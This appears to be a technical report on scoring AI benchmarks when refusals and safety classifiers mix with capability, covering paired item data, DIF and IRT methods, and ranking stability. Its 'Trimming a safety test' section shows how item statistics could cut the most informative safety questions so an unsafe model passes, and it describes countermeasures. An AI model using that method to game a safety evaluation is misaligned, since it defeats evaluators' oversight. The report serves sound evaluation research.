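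### The item-level data

Overall scores can't show which items the safeguards affected or whether the model would have passed them. For that, an evaluator needs each item's results from both versions, with Fable's fallback turned off and its refusals coded. Here is an invented result for 100 items:

| | Mythos right | Mythos wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fable answered | 53 | 17 |
| Fable refused | 27 | 3 |

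If Fable's answers match Mythos's whenever it gives one, Fable scores 53% with refusals counted as wrong and 76% on the items it answered, while its weights could score 80% without refusals. Mythos got 90% of the refused items right, so Fable mostly refused items the model could get right. The two-trait models require assumptions about these hidden answers, but this table contains them.

It remains unclear whether a classifier reacts to the correctness of an answer, because the refused items may just be easier. Repeated runs of each item would help. The most direct method would be to run Fable's classifiers over Mythos's transcripts without letting them block anything. Each run would then have a score and a record of whether Fable's classifiers would have blocked it, so the evaluator could check whether they flag right answers more often than wrong answers to the same question.

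Only Anthropic can do that, since it controls the classifiers and has the transcripts from its own tests. Outside evaluators could not test Mythos 5 at all, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. For version 5.1, vetted life-science organisations can apply for access with relaxed biology safeguards. A laboratory in that programme could give both versions the MedQA questions and publish the paired results item by item.

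## Reporting scores when refusal and capability are mixed

Evaluators rarely have results from the same model with and without its safeguards. Most have a single set of responses that mixes refusal with capability, and the best way to summarise it depends on what the reader wants to know. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of capability is assuming a theory of what capability is, and should start by stating it. Here, that means deciding whether a model that refuses a question counts as unable to answer it.

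### Which number fits which use

| Use of the score | Number that answers the question | Number that misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating what the model could do | Accuracy when it answers, with worst-case bounds | Score with refusals counted as wrong |
| Describing the service a user gets | Score under the product's own settings, including any backup | Accuracy when it answers |
| Judging how safely the model behaves | Refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, side by side | A single refusal rate |

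For the first use, the bounds matter most when the model refuses often. Accuracy on answered items is nearly useless when the model answers only a handful, as with Fable 5 on RareBench. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon should give the most weight to the upper bound, because underestimating the model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

For the second use, counting every non-answer as wrong is often reasonable. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, does this, partly to keep the denominator the same for every model. Most of the "refusals" it describes are GPT-5 models pointing out that a figure is missing, which count as abstentions in this report.

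For the third use, a high refusal rate on dangerous prompts isn't very informative by itself. Nine models in *RefusalBench* refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous biology prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless prompts ranged from 3% to 91%. Averaging several safety benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that an average can count the same behaviour several times, as it would with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which rank models very similarly.

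Tests for social bias should also report refusal rates. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) examines evaluations that filter out refusals and score the content of the remaining answers. These evaluations cannot detect whether a model refuses more questions about one nationality than another. The paper documents uneven refusals in only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and some of them may not reflect bias, because prompts about North Koreans could trigger refusals related to sanctions. However, the scoring method has the same limitation for any model that refuses some questions.

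### A ranking that depends on the scoring rule

Suppose models X and Y take a benchmark of 1,000 items. X refuses 200 items and gets 720 of the other 800 right, which is 90% of the items it answers and 72% of the benchmark. Y answers every item and gets 750 right, or 75%. Y leads by 3 percentage points if refusals count as wrong, and X leads by 15 if the evaluator excludes them.

The worst-case bounds for X run from 72% to 92%, so they don't show which model is more capable. But X would match Y if it answered only 30 of its 200 refused items (15%) correctly, and blind guessing on a test with four answer options would average 25%. So if the refusals come from a policy, X is very probably the more capable model. If a service sends the items X refuses to a backup, X and the backup together beat Y when the backup gets more than 15% of those items right.

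A buyer may also care about wrong answers. X gives 80 and Y gives 250. If a right answer scores one point, a refusal scores zero, and a wrong answer loses a fraction of a point, X scores higher than Y once that fraction exceeds 0.18. A clinic would probably set the penalty above 0.18. Someone who checks every answer anyway might set it at zero and choose Y.

X's 90% and Y's 75% are also computed on different items. Y's accuracy on the 800 items that X answered could be from 69% to 94%, depending on how many of its 750 correct answers are on those items. An evaluator with item-level data can report the actual figure.

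Most of this information fits in a results table. The middle row shows a hypothetical case in which X's developer relaxes its classifier a month later without changing the model.

| Model | Safeguards and test date | Share answered | Accuracy when answered | Combined score | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Classifier 1.0, 2 November | 80% | 90.0% ± 2.1 | 72.0% ± 2.8 | 72.0% to 92.0% |
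| X | Classifier 1.1, 1 December | 95% | 88.0% ± 2.1 | 83.6% ± 2.3 | 83.6% to 88.6% |
| Y | No classifier, 2 November | 100% | 75.0% ± 2.7 | 75.0% ± 2.7 | 75.0% |

The combined score counts refusals as wrong, with the backup turned off. The 95% margins reflect the limited number of items, while the bounds cover only the missing answers, so the two kinds of uncertainty should stay in separate columns. Y's three-point lead in November could be chance, but X's gain of nearly 12 points in December comes entirely from the classifier. If X repeated its earlier answers, it got 116 of the 150 newly answered items right, or 77%.

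The share answered also needs a definition. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for cybersecurity, gives refusal rates beside raw scores on two benchmarks but counts refusals differently on each. A Cybench run counts as refused only if it also failed, whereas a BOTS v1 run counts as refused if the agent refused at any point, even if it later earned points. Subtracting the Cybench rate from 100% gives the share of runs without a failure by refusal, but the same subtraction would be wrong for BOTS v1.

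The notes under the table should include the prompt, because its wording can change the scores. Jo and Wilson reworded the items in eight tasks and ran seven small open-weight models on both versions. Scores on the two versions differed systematically in 38 of the 56 task-model combinations, by up to 15 percentage points.

### What to do with items that show DIF

Wallin and Huang (2026), in the review *Differential Item Functioning*, stress that an analyst cannot decide how to treat an item from a DIF statistic alone. There are four main options, and each has a drawback.

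To compare them, suppose a benchmark has 100 items with a = 1 and b = 0, and models in group B refuse 20 of the items 40% of the time. The analyst trusts 30 of the other 80 as anchors. The table gives the standard error of θ for a group B model of average capability (θ = 0), which would be 0.20 if the model refused nothing.

| Remedy | Content coverage | Standard error of θ | Ease of explanation |
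|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the 20 items | Loses the sensitive subject | 0.22 | Easy |
| Score on the 30 anchors only | Loses 70 items | 0.37 | Easy, if readers accept the anchors |
| Give the 20 items separate parameters in each group | Keeps everything | 0.21 | Hard, because identical responses can earn different values of θ |
| Report capability and willingness separately | Keeps everything, though refused answers remain unknown | 0.21 | Moderate, with two numbers and no single ranking |

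Dropping items reduces precision only slightly here, but it changes what the benchmark covers, so it suits flawed items better than items that a model refuses to answer. *A Rasch analysis of the Burnout Assessment Tool (BAT)* makes the same point about coverage in a questionnaire. Its developers chose each item because it was relevant, so deleting one loses information about an aspect of burnout that they considered important.

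A short set of anchors is less likely to include a biased item, but a biased item in a short set distorts the results more. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items. Three work identically in both groups, and the other two favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 in log-odds. If the analyst uses the item with the 0.8 bias as the only anchor, that group's estimated average ability rises by 0.8, and the three unbiased items appear biased against it by 0.8. The model fits the responses exactly as well as it would with an unbiased anchor, so the analyst can't detect the mistake from the data.

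Using group-specific parameters keeps every item in the score, but a model may not refuse at the same rate as its group. Suppose a group B model with θ = 0 never refuses and passes half of the 20 sensitive items. A typical group B model, which refuses 40% of the time, would need θ = 1.6 to do that. These items therefore make the model's estimated θ too high, because the group B parameters adjust for refusals it never made.

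Reporting refusal and capability separately avoids this problem because it uses each model's own refusals. The evaluator can fit a two-step model or report the two in separate columns of the results table. Separate reporting is usually the best remedy when the log contains refusal codes. Group-specific parameters are more useful when the cause of the DIF is unknown or only pass-fail data are available.

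### The total effect of DIF on a score

*Differential test functioning* (DTF) is the combined effect on a score of all the items with DIF. In its usual form, it is the difference between two groups' expected total scores at the same ability:

DTF(θ) = Σ<sub>j</sub> [P<sub>jB</sub>(θ) − P<sub>jA</sub>(θ)].

In the 100-item example, group B falls short by one item at θ = −2, four at θ = 0 and seven at θ = 2, so a single average would not show that the shortfall grows with ability.

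Halpin (2024), in *Differential test functioning via robust scaling*, measures the effect on the estimated difference in ability between the groups instead. The analyst first fits a 2PL separately in each group, with ability standardised in both. Each item then gives its own estimate of the ability gap:

gap<sub>j</sub> = (d<sub>jA</sub> − d<sub>jB</sub>) / ā<sub>j</sub>,

where d is the item's log-odds of a pass for a member of average ability in that group, and ā is the item's typical discrimination across the two groups. Without DIF, all the items give the same gap apart from sampling error. The *naive* estimate is their plain average. The *robust* estimate gives less weight to items far from the rest and no weight to those beyond what sampling error would explain. Halpin's effect size is the naive estimate minus the robust one.

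Suppose two groups are equally capable. The gap between them is 0 on eight items and 1.5 standard deviations on two items that group B often refuses. The naive estimate ignores the DIF and averages all ten gaps, which makes group A look 0.3 standard deviations more able. The robust estimate is 0.

Halpin applied the method to a 30-item physics test taken by 360 women and 371 men. The naive gap in favour of men was 0.997 standard deviations and the robust gap was 0.884, so DIF exaggerated the gap by about 0.11 standard deviations, but most of the gap remained. *Measuring visual ability in linguistically diverse populations* found a smaller effect. The difference between English and Spanish speakers was 0.51 standard deviations with the DIF items and 0.50 without them.

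Halpin proves that, with enough data, the robust estimate converges to the most common gap among the items. It is therefore correct whenever fewer than half the items have DIF. If the biased items all have different gaps, even two unbiased items are enough. Refusals are harder to handle because a classifier that blocks a whole topic may shift many items by similar amounts. If it shifts every item equally, the naive and robust estimates will give the same wrong answer, and the effect size will be zero.

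The method also needs more models than most evaluators have. In Halpin's simulations, the method needed about 350 test-takers per group to detect the effect 80% of the time. Those simulations covered only uniform DIF, whereas refusals on a capability test produce non-uniform DIF. For AI benchmarks, the method is probably useful mainly for large public collections of open-weight models.

### How far to trust close rankings

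The rescoring of MMLU-Pro on its low-DIF half was part of a September 2026 study in which Zheng and Yang rescored five benchmarks this way. To avoid choosing items that suited the models they were about to rank, they split the accounts that had published the models in half. They used one half's models to find the items with the least DIF and scored the other half's models on those items, then swapped the halves.

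The overall rankings barely changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families switching order. The table covers the pairs that had scored within one percentage point of each other. The last column gives the median for 1,000 random selections of the same length, with the same mix of subjects and difficulty.

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Switched, low-DIF items | Switched, random items |
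|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On the first four benchmarks, choosing low-DIF items changed close rankings much more than shortening the test did. On WinoGrande, choosing low-DIF items had no additional effect, though a random half of the items reversed a third of the close pairs.

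Family differences explain only part of the effect. Close pairs from the same family also switched more often than under random selection, by about 10 percentage points on the first four benchmarks, and no family gained consistently across benchmarks. The size of the effect depends on how the analyst adjusts for capability. With a different multidimensional model, the excess over random selection fell from 17–29 percentage points to 8–23.

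Zheng and Yang do not consider the low-DIF items a better test, and they say their results do not justify removing the others. In practice, readers should treat a lead of less than one point as a tie unless it holds on a different set of items. This is more important when models refuse items, because a model that declines 1% of them can lose a full point from refusals alone.

### Trimming a safety test

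Item statistics can also help someone weaken a test on purpose. Ai2 found that a well-chosen 10% of the questions in its 16 benchmarks generally showed nearly the same relative strengths among the models as the full set. But Ai2 warns that the same statistics would let someone remove the most informative safety questions so that an unsafe model passes.

Suppose a safety test has 100 harmful requests. Almost every model refuses 80 of them, and the other 20 separate cautious models from compliant ones. A model that refuses 78 of the 80 and 4 of the 20 scores 82% on the full test and 97.5% on the 80 alone.

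A DIF analysis could even make the cut look justified, because it may flag those 20 requests as unfair to a developer whose models fail them more often than other models with the same total score. An evaluator can guard against this by setting the rule for selecting items before seeing the developer's results and by publishing the full-test score next to the shortened one. Ai2 notes that people can already trim tests with existing tools, and considers the added transparency worth the risk.

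### Judging someone else's audit

A reader can learn a good deal about an audit's reliability from six questions.

- How many independent models does it include? Versions of one model and repeated runs add little. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, compared four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions. The tools that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed.
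- How did the auditors code refusals? They should separate refusals from abstentions, unreadable answers and fallback, and say what counts as a refusal in a long task.
- What did they match the models on? The matching score should leave out items that one group refuses, and on a safety test it should not be too narrow.
- How often is the judge wrong, and does it refuse? Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one judge model declined a quarter of the items in a task about relevance, while another declined none of the same prompts. Software that records a judge's refusal as a formatting error would hide this.
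- Which versions did they test? The audit should give the date, the safeguards, the backup and the version of the benchmark. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, the original HarmBench and the HELM version do not even use the same judge.
- Are the item-level data public? *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (2026) argues that evaluations need such data for detailed diagnosis and evidence of validity. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a shared format and a public repository, and its researchers used the records to fit IRT models to three very different datasets. For an audit of refusals, the published data should include the refusal codes.
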